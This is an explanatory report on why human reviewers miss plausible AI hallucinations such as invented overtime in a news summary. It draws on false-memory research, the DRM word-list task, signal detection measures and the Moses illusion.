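# Schema-Consistent Fabrication in AI and Why Reviewers Miss Plausible Errors

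## What is a schema-consistent fabrication?

A schema-consistent fabrication is a false or unsupported statement that an AI model presents as fact and that fits what a reader would expect in that context. The concern is that people who check a model's output catch absurd errors but miss believable ones. Psychologists found long ago that people readily accept a word or detail that was never there if it fits with what was there, but it is still unclear whether this explains why reviewers might miss plausible errors.

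*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting model errors, gives one such error as an example of fabricated detail. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from 2024, summarised a news story about a ramp agent, an airport worker who handles aircraft and baggage on the ground. The only details the story gave about his working day were that he started at 5 a.m. and that his shift was due to end at 2:30 p.m. The summary added that he had been working overtime, that he was reportedly exhausted, and that Alaska Airlines was investigating the cause of the error. None of this was in the story.

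All three additions are typical of such a story. Early shifts make people tired, and airlines do look into mistakes. If the summary had also said that the agent was a former Olympic fencer, the article would have supported that claim no better than it supports the overtime, but a reader would probably have questioned the fencing.

A schema is organised general knowledge, built from repeated experience, of what a kind of thing or event usually contains. *To update or to create?* (Sekeres, Schomaker and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic giving a first talk at a new university, who doesn't know the hall or the projector but knows roughly how the hour will go. The paper also reviews an experiment with film clips, in which a clip of a family having dinner matched everyday experience and one of a woman squeezing cheese did not. The ramp agent's story also fits a schema, something like "worker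 makes a costly mistake", which can include overtime, fatigue and an inquiry.

A fabrication is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Many writers call it a hallucination, and some include plausibility in the definition. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines AI hallucinations as inaccurate outputs that appear plausible. That is a reasonable description of most hallucinations, but if all of them are plausible by definition, nobody can test whether reviewers miss the plausible ones more often. A fabrication therefore doesn't have to be plausible in this report. The overtime and the fencer are both fabrications, but only the overtime is schema-consistent.

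The last basic term, associative lure, comes from memory research. It means an item that was not in the material but is strongly associated with what was. In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, people study a list of related words and often "remember" a related word that was never on it. *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task* gives a typical list: table, sit, legs, seat, couch, desk. The missing word, "chair", is called the critical lure. Researchers predict how likely people are to falsely remember it using backward associative strength, which measures how strongly the studied words, on average, bring the lure to mind when people say the first word they think of. "Exhausted" seems to play the same role in the ramp agent's story as "chair" does here, but this is an analogy, and much depends on whether it holds.

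### What makes a false detail believable?

"Plausible" can mean that a detail fits the schema, that the surrounding words bring it to mind, that the sentence reads well, or that the claim is nearly true. Most believable errors have several of these properties, but each can occur without the others.

Fitting a schema is different from word association. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from supplied source material, and had annotators mark every unsupported stretch of text. In one example, a customer praises a restaurant's amazing happy hour and great people. The model's response adds that the happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Those times seem reasonable to anyone who knows what a happy hour is, but few people would say "seven" if asked what word "amazing", "happy" and "people" brought to mind. The opposite is true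 of "the nurse approved the hospital's bond issue", where "nurse" and "hospital" are closely associated but nurses don't approve bond issues.

Psychologists have measured a related difference in word lists. *How gist and association affect false memory* (Chang, Brainerd and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier norms in which people rated how well the words in a list fit together in meaning. Those ratings correlated with backward associative strength at .49, well below the .85 at which the researchers would have treated the two as one measure. A theme that runs through a list is not quite a schema for an event, so the result supports the distinction only by analogy.

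How fluent a sentence is has little to do with what it claims. Language models write almost everything smoothly, including absurd claims. "The agent, a former Olympic fencer, declined to comment" would read normally in a newspaper. Shao suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone may make fabrications credible, but adds that this still needs empirical testing. Fluency can't be the only reason readers miss fabrications, because then they would miss the fencer as easily as the overtime.

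Reviewers can also miss an error because it is close to the truth. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) revisits the RAGTruth labels and finds errors that the original annotators had left unmarked. One source said an illness had affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". No schema makes 100 sick passengers more plausible than 95, so the annotators more likely missed the error because both numbers also appear in the source. By contrast, nothing in the article about the ramp agent suggests that he was working overtime.

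So when someone reports that reviewers miss "plausible" errors, any of the four properties could be the reason, and a study in which all four vary together can't show which.

### False to what?

A fabrication can contradict a source, add to it, or misstate the world. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, classifies statements as supported, contradicted or undetermined by a given body of evidence. An addition to the source, such as the happy-hour times, is undetermined. Bar-Shalom and colleagues give an example of a contradiction. Two different models wrote overviews of The Lark, a restaurant in Santa Barbara, from a business record that shows it closed on Mondays, and both overviews listed it as open Monday through Sunday.

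The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for additions that the source can't verify. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead uses "extrinsic" for a failure of the model's own knowledge, regardless of what any source contains. Because usage varies, "contradiction" and "addition" are less ambiguous terms.

Belikova and Rykov distinguish faithfulness, which means being true to a source, from factuality, which means being true to the world. *The Map of Misbelief* gives an example in which the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but contradicts the text. Material a model adds to a source can also be true. One response that Bar-Shalom and colleagues examined included an accurate explanation of DNA replication that did not appear in the passage it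 was supposed to rely on.

Niu and colleagues label details that the source doesn't support as hallucination, because language models are relatively likely to make errors when they generate detailed facts. They add a tag when the content may still be true. The tag covers 1,928 of their 14,289 marked spans (13.5%), and about 29% of those in question answering. A reviewer who lets a tagged span through has missed an error under a faithfulness rule, but may not have missed one under a factuality rule. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes, the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, so anyone counting errors has to choose a rule first.

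Schema-consistent fabrications are probably most common among the additions, because people (and apparently models) fill gaps in a source with general knowledge. Niu and colleagues have a similar category called subtle introduction of baseless information. It covers inferred details and sentiments, and its definition mentions commonly observed norms. Besides the happy hour, their examples include a recipe that lists onions and bacon, which the model changed to *cooked* onions and bacon. The match is imperfect because they define the category by how the text goes beyond its source, without considering what readers expected. The Lark example also shows that a contradiction can be just as ordinary as an addition, since many restaurants do open every day.

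### With the source at hand, or without it

Reviewers may check a text with the original material in front of them (source-present review) or with only memory and general knowledge (source-absent review). The RAGTruth annotators did source-present review, with the source material and all six responses to it on one screen. Someone who reads a summary to avoid reading the article is doing source-absent review.

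In the ramp agent example, a source-present reviewer can search the article for "overtime" and see that it isn't there. A source-absent reviewer has only general knowledge to judge whether the detail is plausible, and because overtime is plausible for a ramp agent, that knowledge makes the fabrication seem correct.

Reviewers can miss an added detail even when they have the source. They can catch a contradiction by finding one conflicting line, but to catch an addition they have to check that the detail appears nowhere in the source, and they only start that search if the detail raises a doubt. RAGTruth's annotators were paid graduates, and two of them labelled each response independently. Still, *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* lists 676 responses in which they had marked no errors and the revised labels contain at least one.

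### Measuring what a reviewer misses

The miss rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer does not flag. It is misleading on its own because a reviewer who flags every sentence has a miss rate of zero without having distinguished errors from correct statements. Psychologists address this with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on uncertain evidence that also accounts for how often the reviewer flags correct statements.

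| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement is a fabrication** | Hit | Miss |
| **Statement is correct** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of fabrications that the reviewer flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct statements that the reviewer flags. From these two numbers come two measures, which *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of perception, writes out in the standard form:

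d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A rate of .50 becomes 0, .84 becomes about 1, and .16 becomes about −1. The formulas rest on a model in which every statement gives the reviewer some feeling of wrongness, and the reviewer flags a statement when that feeling exceeds a personal threshold. The feeling varies from statement to statement but is stronger on average for errors. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average feeling for errors and the average for correct statements. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag statements. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out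 the calculations. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 need a small correction first, because z is infinite there.

OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two imaginary people taking a face-recognition test. The first has a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .16, and the second has rates of .98 and .50. Both have a d' of 2.0, so they distinguish old faces from new ones equally well, even though the first averages 84% correct over old and new faces and the second 74%. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second, who says "yes" much more readily.

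Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same framework for people who oversee AI, with errors in the output as the thing to detect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers, also records whether the reviewer's stated reason names the actual fault, because a generally suspicious reviewer will reject some bad outputs by luck. For example, a reviewer who flags the ramp-agent summary for its clumsy style has not detected the overtime error.

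### The hypothesis

The central hypothesis is this: the more strongly the context suggests a false detail, the more often reviewers miss it.

Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of how strongly the context suggests a detail that doesn't depend on which errors people missed. Otherwise the claim is circular, because an error would count as strongly suggested just because people missed it. One could show readers the true part of the story, ask what else probably happened, and count how many mention overtime. The hypothesis predicts that readers miss a false detail more often when more people guess it, among details of similar fluency and similar distance from the truth. If the miss rate stays flat, or rises only because the expected details were also closer to the truth, the hypothesis is wrong.

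A rising miss rate could mean that reviewers have become less willing to flag expected details, or that they have got worse at telling true ones from false ones. In an invented example, a reviewer flags 84% of surprising fabrications and 16% of surprising truths, which gives a sensitivity (d') of 2 and a response bias (c) of 0. The same reviewer flags only 50% of expected fabrications, so the miss rate rises from 16% to 50%. If the reviewer flags 2% of expected truths, d' is still about 2 but c has risen to about 1, which means the reviewer is less willing to flag expected details, whether true or false. If the reviewer flags 16% of expected truths, d' has dropped to about 1, which means the reviewer is worse at telling true from false. Urging people to be more suspicious might help in the first case, though it would also cause more false alarms. In the second case, it would mostly cause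 false alarms. A study that plants expected fabrications but includes no expected truths can't show which case applies.

None of this has been established. The hypothesis combines the psychology of false memory and reading with research on errors in AI output, and evidence from one field may not apply to the other. The intuition is common. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, a news piece from May 2026, says that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch while users miss convincing ones, but it cites no experiment that compares them.

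There are also decent reasons to doubt that DRM results transfer to reviewers. DRM lures are single words rather than whole claims like fabrications. Participants also can't see the list during the test, whereas a reviewer may have the source open. If so, false memory can't fully explain a missed error, because the reviewer could check the text instead of remembering it. The hypothesis would then have to be that reviewers don't check because an expected detail gives them no reason to.

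## What do false-memory experiments show about associated lures?

In the DRM task, people often report the missing word, and do so confidently. Psychologists have repeated the experiment in thousands of studies and can predict fairly well which lists will produce the error, but they agree less about its cause.

The psychologist E. A. Kirkpatrick reported this kind of error in 1894, before there were experiments designed to study it. Kirkpatrick read ten common words aloud to students. On hearing "spool", "thimble" and "knife", many immediately thought of "thread", "needle" and "fork", and many later gave those words as part of the list. Kirkpatrick thought the students were reporting honestly, but discussed the errors in only one paragraph, near the end of a paper on another subject.

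### One list from start to finish

In the modern DRM task, a participant hears fifteen words, one after another:

*bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy*

The participant then writes down as many of the fifteen words as possible, in any order, and is told not to guess. All fifteen are words that people give when asked what "sleep" brings to mind, but "sleep" itself is not on the list. *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, by Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, reports data on 36 such lists. For this list, 61% of people wrote down "sleep", and they recalled the words they had heard at the same average rate. When a later recognition test asked whether "sleep" had been on a list, 80% said yes.

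James Deese built the first lists of this kind in 1959. Deese read people 36 lists of twelve words, each made of associates of one missing word, and asked for free recall after each list. The missing word appeared in 42% of recalls for the "needle" list and in none for the "butterfly" list. Deese wanted to know how associations guide recall in general and paid little attention to the errors, and few researchers used the method for decades.

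*Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) revived Deese's word-list method with two experiments. The first used the six lists that had produced the most false recall in Deese's study. People recalled the associated word missing from each list 40% of the time, and later recognised it with high confidence. An average list would produce a lower rate, because these six were chosen for their high rates. The second experiment used 24 fifteen-word lists, many of them new, and false recall rose to 55%. On the recognition test, people accepted the missing words about as often as the words they had heard.

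For each word they accepted, participants in that second experiment also marked "remember" if they could recall the moment of hearing it, or "know" if they were merely sure it had been there. They gave "remember" answers to the absent words about as often as to the real ones, even though they had no moment of hearing to recall. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, review much later work with the same result. For instance, when two speakers take turns reading the lists, people will confidently say which speaker read a word that neither of them read.

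According to Coane and colleagues, four or five related words are enough to produce the effect, and the false memory can last for weeks or months. Researchers have found the effect in many languages, including Chinese and Japanese, and in every age group they have tested.

### Why some lists work and others fail

Researchers build all DRM lists the same way, but false recall varies widely between them. Stadler and colleagues found rates of 60% or more for "window", "sleep", "smell" and "doctor", and only 10% for "king". The table covers nine lists from a set of 55. Its second column gives the average share of people who respond to a list word with the missing word.

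| Missing word | Backward associative strength | Falsely recalled | Falsely recognised | List words correctly recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| window | .184 | 65% | 84% | 63% |
| sleep | .431 | 61% | 80% | 61% |
| sweet | .172 | 54% | 78% | 63% |
| rubber | .033 | 32% | 67% | 53% |
| wish | .012 | 29% | 80% | 58% |
| fruit | .202 | 20% | 45% | 71% |
| king | .230 | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| butterfly | .045 | 1% | 26% | 70% |
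| bitter | .011 | 1% | 26% | 68% |

"Sweet" and "bitter" show why the direction of the association matters. Both are common words for tastes, and their lists share "sour", "taste" and "chocolate", but people falsely recalled "sweet" 54% of the time and "bitter" 1%. About 44% of people say "sweet" when they see "bitter", while only 2% say "bitter" when they see "sweet". So a list of words related to "bitter" does not bring "bitter" to mind, although "bitter" would bring many of them to mind.

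For the "sleep" list, the strengths range from .730 for "nap" to .024 for "blanket" and zero for "peace". Their average, .431, is the highest of all 55 lists.

In 2001 Roediger's laboratory used multiple regression to estimate how much each of seven factors contributed to false recall across the 55 lists when the others were held constant. Three factors were the missing word's length, how common it is and how concrete it is. The other four were the association from the list to the missing word, the association in the opposite direction, the number of links among the list words, and how well people recalled the list itself. Together the seven accounted for 68% of the variation in false recall. Any analysis could have accounted for at most about 81%, because the rates are a little noisy. Rates from one half of the participants correlated at .90 with rates from the other half.

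Hutchison and Balota note in *Decoupling semantic and associative information in false memories* (2005) that backward associative strength was by far the best predictor of false recall. The correlation was .73, somewhat below the .87 that Deese had found with 36 lists. Recall of the list also mattered. When people recalled more of the real words, they added the false one less often (a correlation of −.43). With everything else held constant, backward strength accounted for about 36% of the variation and list recall for about 12%. None of the other five factors made a reliable independent contribution.

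Lists that people recall well produce less false recall, which rules out the simple explanation that writing down "snooze" and "doze" brings "sleep" to mind. If it did, those lists would produce more false recall, and people who wrote down more list words would also make the error more often.

The same seven factors predicted false recognition less well, explaining 48% of the variation. Backward strength correlated with it at only .43, and recall of the list was now the better predictor (−.52). The list for "wish" hardly brings the word to mind, yet people recognised it as often as they did "sleep". The recognition tests always came after recall, so some errors may have carried over from recall. Still, someone checking a document judges a detail that is already in front of them, which is closer to recognising than to recalling, so the lower figure for recognition is probably the more relevant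 one.

A correlation across lists doesn't prove that association causes the error, since "sleep" and "butterfly" differ in many ways. Hutchison and Balota describe an experiment by Robinson and Roediger that avoids this problem by keeping the missing word the same and changing the list. Every list had fifteen words, of which 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 were associates of the missing word. False recall was 3% with three associates, 15% with six and 30% with all fifteen. This is good evidence that association is one cause of false recall. Something else must also matter, because the "king" list produces so little false recall despite having a higher backward strength than the "window" list.

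### Three explanations

Roediger and colleagues explain the illusion with the activation-monitoring framework. On this account, related words are linked in memory. Hearing "bed" activates that word, and some of the activation spreads to "sleep". "Rest" and "awake" add more. By the end of the list, "sleep" may be as active as the words the person heard, and the person may even have consciously thought of it. At the test, "sleep" comes to mind easily, and the person has to work out whether they heard it or only thought of it, a step psychologists call source monitoring. If this step fails, the person writes down "sleep" as one of the words they heard.

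The framework has one process that causes errors and another that catches them. Stronger backward association should therefore produce more errors, and it does. Weaker monitoring should also produce more errors, and Coane and colleagues cite evidence that people with greater working memory make fewer of them and older adults make more. Activation should spread without effort, and the illusion does persist when people are doing something else at the same time or do not know they should be learning the words. The framework also fits the role of list recall, because when a person clearly remembers hearing each real word, a word without such a memory stands out.

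In Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, an experience leaves two records: a verbatim trace of particulars, such as the word "doze" in a certain voice, and a gist trace of the general meaning, in this case that the words were about sleeping. "Sleep" has no verbatim trace but matches the gist closely, possibly better than any word on the list, so a person relying on gist will accept it as a word from the list. Verbatim memory can prevent this, because someone who clearly recalls "slumber" and "snooze" may realise that they heard those words and not "sleep".

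Because verbatim traces fade faster than gist, the theory predicts that false memories should outlast true ones. It also predicts more errors when a list has a more coherent theme. Coane and colleagues cite studies that support each prediction, and one that contradicts the first. The theory's weak point used to be measurement, because researchers could only infer how much gist a list contained from the number of errors it caused, and so couldn't use gist to explain those errors. Ratings of how well a list's words fit together, like those that Chang, Brainerd and colleagues discuss, are an attempt to measure gist independently of the errors.

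Global matching models do without both spreading activation and gist. The best known is MINERVA2, by Douglas Hintzman. Each studied word leaves its own trace, which is a row of features. At the test, the model compares the test word with every trace at once. The similarity S between the word and a trace is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for an unrelated word, and the word's total familiarity is the sum of the cubed similarities over the fifteen traces:

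familiarity = S₁³ + S₂³ + … + S₁₅³

Cubing makes close matches count for much more than loose ones. Suppose, in an invented example, that "sleep" has a similarity of .5 to every word on the list, and that the list words have a similarity of .25 to one another. A studied word such as "doze" matches its own trace perfectly, which contributes 1, and the other fourteen traces contribute about .016 each, for a total of roughly 1.2. For "sleep", all fifteen traces contribute .125 each, for a total of about 1.9, so the absent word feels more familiar than the studied one. An unrelated word scores close to zero.

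A model like this doesn't depend on what people knew before the experiment, so it can explain why they also falsely recognise made-up words and abstract pictures after studying similar ones. Spreading activation can't easily explain this, because made-up words aren't in anyone's network. But the modeller is fairly free to choose the features, which makes the model hard to refute.

Ordinary lists make it hard to separate association from meaning, because words that bring each other to mind usually have related meanings. Hutchison and Balota avoided this problem by building lists around words with two meanings. In one list, the missing word is "fall". Half of the list is about tripping (stumble, slip, rise, trip, faint, clumsy) and half is about the season (autumn, season, spring, leaves, brisk, harvest). All twelve words are associated with "fall", but they share no theme. Each comparison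 list had twelve words that all related to one meaning of the missing word, with the same total associative strength.

If the theme produces the false memory, adding six words about sleeping to six others about sleeping should increase it considerably, while adding six words about autumn to six about tripping should not increase it. If association produces it, the added words should increase it equally in both cases. In five experiments, false memory did not differ between the two kinds of list. This was true on recall and recognition tests, whether the two meanings came in separate blocks or mixed together, and whether each word appeared for 1.2 seconds or for less than a tenth of a second. Although the theme didn't make people more likely to remember the missing word, they did notice it. Their memory for the real words differed between the two kinds of list, and in a sixth experiment they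 judged the missing word to be more closely related to lists with a single meaning.

This is strong evidence that word association is enough to create the illusion, at least in lists. It counts against the gist account more than against the other two. But Coane and colleagues, who review many other kinds of list, conclude that none of the theories readily explains everything. The dispute matters beyond word lists because a schema is much more like a theme than a set of word associations. If DRM errors come almost entirely from associations between words, we can learn less from them about a plausible sentence in a summary than it appears.

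A fourth possibility is that people don't falsely remember anything. Miller and Wolford argued in 1999 that participants notice what a list is about and then, on the recognition test, become readier to say yes to words on that subject. In signal detection terms, they adopt a laxer criterion for related words. The measured criterion is indeed laxer for the missing words. But other researchers pointed out that it would also look laxer if those words felt more familiar than other unheard words, so the measure doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

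Other evidence counts against the criterion account. The strategy requires a person who sees "sleep" at the test to think back from it to the list, so the association from "sleep" to the list words should predict the errors. That association had almost no correlation with false recall or false recognition. The lists were all built to be strong in that direction, so the correlation could be low because the association varied little. But then the strategy should have worked on every list, and people would have accepted "bitter" about as often as "sweet", which they did not.

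### Warnings and distinctive details

In some experiments, researchers warned participants before the list began that the words would all be related to one missing word, and that they should try not to remember it. Coane and colleagues report that such warnings reduce the error but do not eliminate it, which suggests that carelessness is not the only cause. The illusion also appears again when the same participants repeat the experiment, even though they already know the task.

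Warnings reduce errors much more when they come before the list, because people can look for the missing word while they listen and label it as the one that isn't there. When researchers warned participants only after the list, just before the recognition test, the errors barely declined, presumably because "sleep" already felt like one of the words. Drawing attention to the source of a memory can even increase false recognition, as it did when Hicks and Marsh asked people whether they had heard each word or generated it themselves.

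Making the real words more distinctive reduces false recognition of the missing word, even though it gives no information about that word. Showing a picture with each word has this effect, and so does presenting the words in writing instead of aloud. More time per word and repeated study of the list often help too. In each case people gain specific details about the words they encountered, and can reject a word for which they have no such details. Thinking harder about the list is less reliable, because attention to what the words mean can also strengthen their links to the missing word, raising both correct and false memory. None of these methods brings false memory down to the level of unrelated words.

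### Memory for stories and rooms

Long before Deese, Frederic Bartlett studied the same kind of error with material closer to ordinary life. In *Remembering* (1932), he had English readers study a Native American legend, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it after intervals of minutes to years. Their versions grew shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, and a seal hunt became a fishing trip. Readers left out events that made little sense to them, or added a reason for them. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from a general impression and fill it in with what they already know. His evidence is mostly quoted retellings, without systematic counts or a comparison group, so it is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as a test.

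William Brewer and James Treyens ran a more controlled study in 1981. They asked people to wait briefly in what looked like a graduate student's office, then took them to another room and asked, without warning, what had been in it. Some recalled books, although the researchers had made sure there were none. Coane and colleagues cite this as a typical schema-driven error, in which people use knowledge of what offices contain to fill a gap in what they noticed.

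In the office study, recognising the room as an office is enough to bring "books" to mind. No particular object has to do so, in the way that "nap" brings "sleep" to mind in a DRM list. This makes the office study a closer match than the word lists for a fabricated detail in a summary, such as the overtime in the story about the ramp agent. But the study is also harder to interpret, because a person who writes "books" may have a false memory of seeing them or may be reasoning that an academic's office surely had some. Word lists leave much less room for such reasoning, and participants have clear instructions against it.

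### When people remember the unexpected better

Most studies find that people remember things that fit a schema better than things that don't, but some find the reverse. Much of the disagreement seems to come from when and how researchers test memory.

van Kesteren, Rijpkema and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidation Differentially Modulates Schema Effects on Memory for Items and Associations*, varied both. On each trial a participant saw a decorative pattern and the name of an object on a screen while feeling a fabric hidden underneath it, and imagined the three combined. Half of the combinations made sense, such as a leather jacket. The others did not, such as a lace umbrella. There were 200 trials and 69 participants, all of them young women. One group took the memory tests immediately, another after 20 hours and the last after 48 hours.

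In the first test, people judged only whether a pattern was old or new. Immediately after learning, they did no better on patterns from sensible combinations than on patterns from odd ones, but after 20 or 48 hours they did better on the sensible ones. In the second test, people saw a pattern and chose which of three objects had gone with it. They did better on sensible combinations from the start, and this advantage did not change reliably over time. So the same people, with the same material, could show a schema effect or not depending on the test. The paper also cites earlier studies in which people chose between an object they had seen and a very similar one. Those studies usually tested people immediately and found better memory for objects that did not belong.

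That last result hints at a drawback of schemas. Knowing that the room was a kitchen helps a person remember that it had a kettle, but perhaps not which kettle. Sweegers, Coleman and colleagues (2015), in *Mental Schemas Hamper Memory Storage of Goal-Irrelevant Information*, tested this idea by teaching participants a schema. Its rules linked types of face to types of home (for example, stout people without hats live in the caravan). The next day, participants learned the homes of 72 new faces. The rules gave the right answer for half of the faces, and participants had to learn the rest one by one.

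As one would expect, people learned the faces that followed a rule better, choosing the right home for 96% of them by the end of training, compared with 78% of the others. A surprise test then mixed the faces with slightly altered copies and entirely new faces. People correctly called 46% of the faces with a rule old, compared with 60% of those without one, and mistook 18% of the faces with a rule for new ones, compared with 7% of the others. They did not accept more of the altered copies when the face fitted a rule, calling about 21% of those old, compared with 25% when it didn't. Based on these averages, sensitivity (d') for telling a face from its altered copy is about 0.7 with a rule and 0.9 without.

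Sweegers and colleagues interpret this as shallow learning. A person who can get the answer from "stout, no hat" has no reason to look closely at the nose. The experiment shows that a useful schema can leave people with fewer of the details they would need to notice a substitution. Unlike the office study, it shows no tendency to accept false details because they fit. If anything, participants were slightly more reluctant to call a fitting face old.

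Age affects how much memory relies on schemas rather than details. In DRM studies, older adults usually recall fewer of the real words than younger adults do, but at least as many false ones. Xu and Huan (2026), in *Aging Weakens Memory for Schema-Deviant Objects*, looked for a similar pattern with pictures by comparing 26 adults aged 18 to 26 with 29 aged 59 to 75. Participants first saw part of an object, such as a pair of rabbit ears, for long enough to imagine the whole. They then saw the complete picture, which could be a rabbit, a magician's hat with rabbit ears (odd, but it makes sense), or a tiger with rabbit ears (which doesn't make sense).

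Immediately afterwards, participants saw the ears again and, if they remembered them, chose among the three pictures. When the right answer was the odd but sensible object, older adults wrongly chose the ordinary one (the rabbit) in 14% of trials and the other strange object in 2%. The figures for younger adults were 4% and 0%. Guessing would have split the errors evenly between the two wrong pictures, so the older group's errors were clearly biased towards the object the ears had led them to expect.

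With the senseless objects, the older adults' extra errors were less specific to the ordinary picture. They chose the ordinary picture in 16% of trials and the other strange one in 8%, compared with 7% and 1% for the younger adults. They made more errors of both kinds, and the age difference was not reliably larger for the ordinary picture. Neither group remembered the senseless objects better than the ordinary ones. Older adults correctly identified 91% of the ordinary objects, 84% of the odd but sensible ones and 76% of the senseless ones. The younger adults' scores fell slightly in the same order, from 99% to 92%, but the differences were too small to be reliable.

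Even the older adults' error rates are far below the 55% false recall in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment. The tasks differ in many respects, but it probably matters a great deal that Xu and Huan showed the true picture next to the expected one, so participants could compare the two. In a DRM recognition test, people judge "sleep" with nothing to compare it to.

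## Why do readers, experts included, miss errors they know enough to catch?

Readers can make a similar mistake with the whole text still in front of them. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", people usually answer "two", even when they know that Noah had the ark. This failure to notice a wrong but related word in a sentence, despite knowing the right one, is called the Moses illusion.

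The Moses illusion also occurs with non-biblical subjects. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked participants to name the person who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball, and the Mexican dip made with mashed-up artichokes. Participants usually answered such questions as if they had read "Cinderella" and "avocados". Like reviewers without access to the source, they had only general knowledge to rely on.

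### Ruling out ignorance

People often miss the error in the Moses illusion even when they know the relevant fact. Erickson and Mattson, who published the first study of the illusion in 1981, warned participants that some questions might be distorted and have no answer, then included four such questions. They also tested whether each participant knew the fact behind each question, and excluded the questions where the participant did not. Participants still answered the distorted questions as if they were valid 52.3% of the time, as Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) report in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*.

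*Moses and the Ark*, Büttner's (2002) thesis reviewing the early research, describes how Erickson and Mattson had participants read each question aloud before answering it. The people who answered "two" had already said "Moses" aloud, so they hadn't simply skipped the name.

Speckmann and Unkelbach repeated the knowledge check on a larger scale. They asked 200 people 40 questions online, half of them distorted, and then asked for all 40 facts directly. People knew 73% of the facts. Excluding the questions whose facts a person didn't know lowered the rate of illusory answers only from 54% to 52%.

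This kind of check may even be too strict. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found that people who miss an error become more likely to use it in later answers. Someone who has just read about Moses and the ark may therefore name Moses in the knowledge check, and the researchers will mistake this for ignorance and discard the answer. Bottoms and her co-authors conclude that the usual analysis probably understates the illusion.

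People may also notice the error but, out of politeness, answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some participants to take each question literally and report any errors, and others to overlook small errors and answer the intended question. If everyone notices the errors, the literal task should be easier, because overlooking an error takes an extra step. Büttner reports that the people told to overlook errors were instead both faster and more accurate.

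Speckmann and Unkelbach also made it easy to object by printing "can't say" as one of four choices under every question. Their 98 students still chose the illusory answer to 49% of the distorted questions. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones. Those averages give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.0 and a criterion (c) of about 0.8, which means the students could tell distorted questions from sound ones to some extent but were reluctant to object to either.

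### How close the wrong word has to be

In their third experiment, Erickson and Mattson varied the name in the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" They used Adam, Abraham and Nixon as well as Moses, and found that names closer in meaning to Noah fooled more people. With Nixon, the illusion disappeared.

Beucler and colleagues first measured this closeness by asking 25 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how similar each distorted question was to the original. Questions with a close substitute, such as Moses, averaged 39, and those with a more distant one, such as Goliath, averaged 23. Another 200 people then answered the questions. With no time limit, they caught 30% of the close substitutes and 47% of the distant ones. The more strongly related words therefore got past more readers, as the report's central hypothesis would predict. But readers also missed the distant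 substitutes more than half the time, so a loose connection, such as Goliath also being a biblical figure, is apparently often enough.

Names that are close in meaning differ from other names in many ways, so it is hard to know which difference readers are responding to. In 1990, Van Oostendorp and Kok avoided this problem by creating the association themselves. According to Büttner, they taught people pairs that strengthened the link between a wrong name and the rest of its sentence, and people then missed the wrong name more often. This is good evidence that association itself contributes to the illusion, much as varying the number of associates in a word list showed that association contributes to false recall.

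Sound matters too. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked, for example, about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People missed the wrong Armstrong as often as they missed Moses. They missed a wrong name even more often when it resembled the right one in both sound and meaning, as when Lyndon Johnson replaces Andrew Johnson, since both were vice-presidents who succeeded an assassinated president. Büttner objects that the two Armstrongs are also related in meaning, since both were famous Americans. Still, a reviewer could evidently miss a wrong name partly because it looks or sounds like the right one, and a study of plausible errors would have to separate that effect from how well the name fits the schema.

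### A rough match, then a closer look

The psychologist Lynne Reder and several colleagues explain the illusion by partial matching, a two-stage process. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, call this the best supported account.

The question first brings the story of the ark to mind, and the reader roughly compares the two by features of meaning rather than exact words. Moses shares many of Noah's features, since he is also an Old Testament figure to whom God gave commands involving water. "Animals" and "ark" match the story exactly. The reader answers if the overall match is good enough, and stops to inspect the question carefully only if the match is poor, as it is with Nixon.

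Letting small mismatches pass is a sensible way to read most of the time. People often misspeak and paraphrase, so what they say rarely matches a listener's memory word for word. A listener who examined every small mismatch would struggle to keep up with the conversation.

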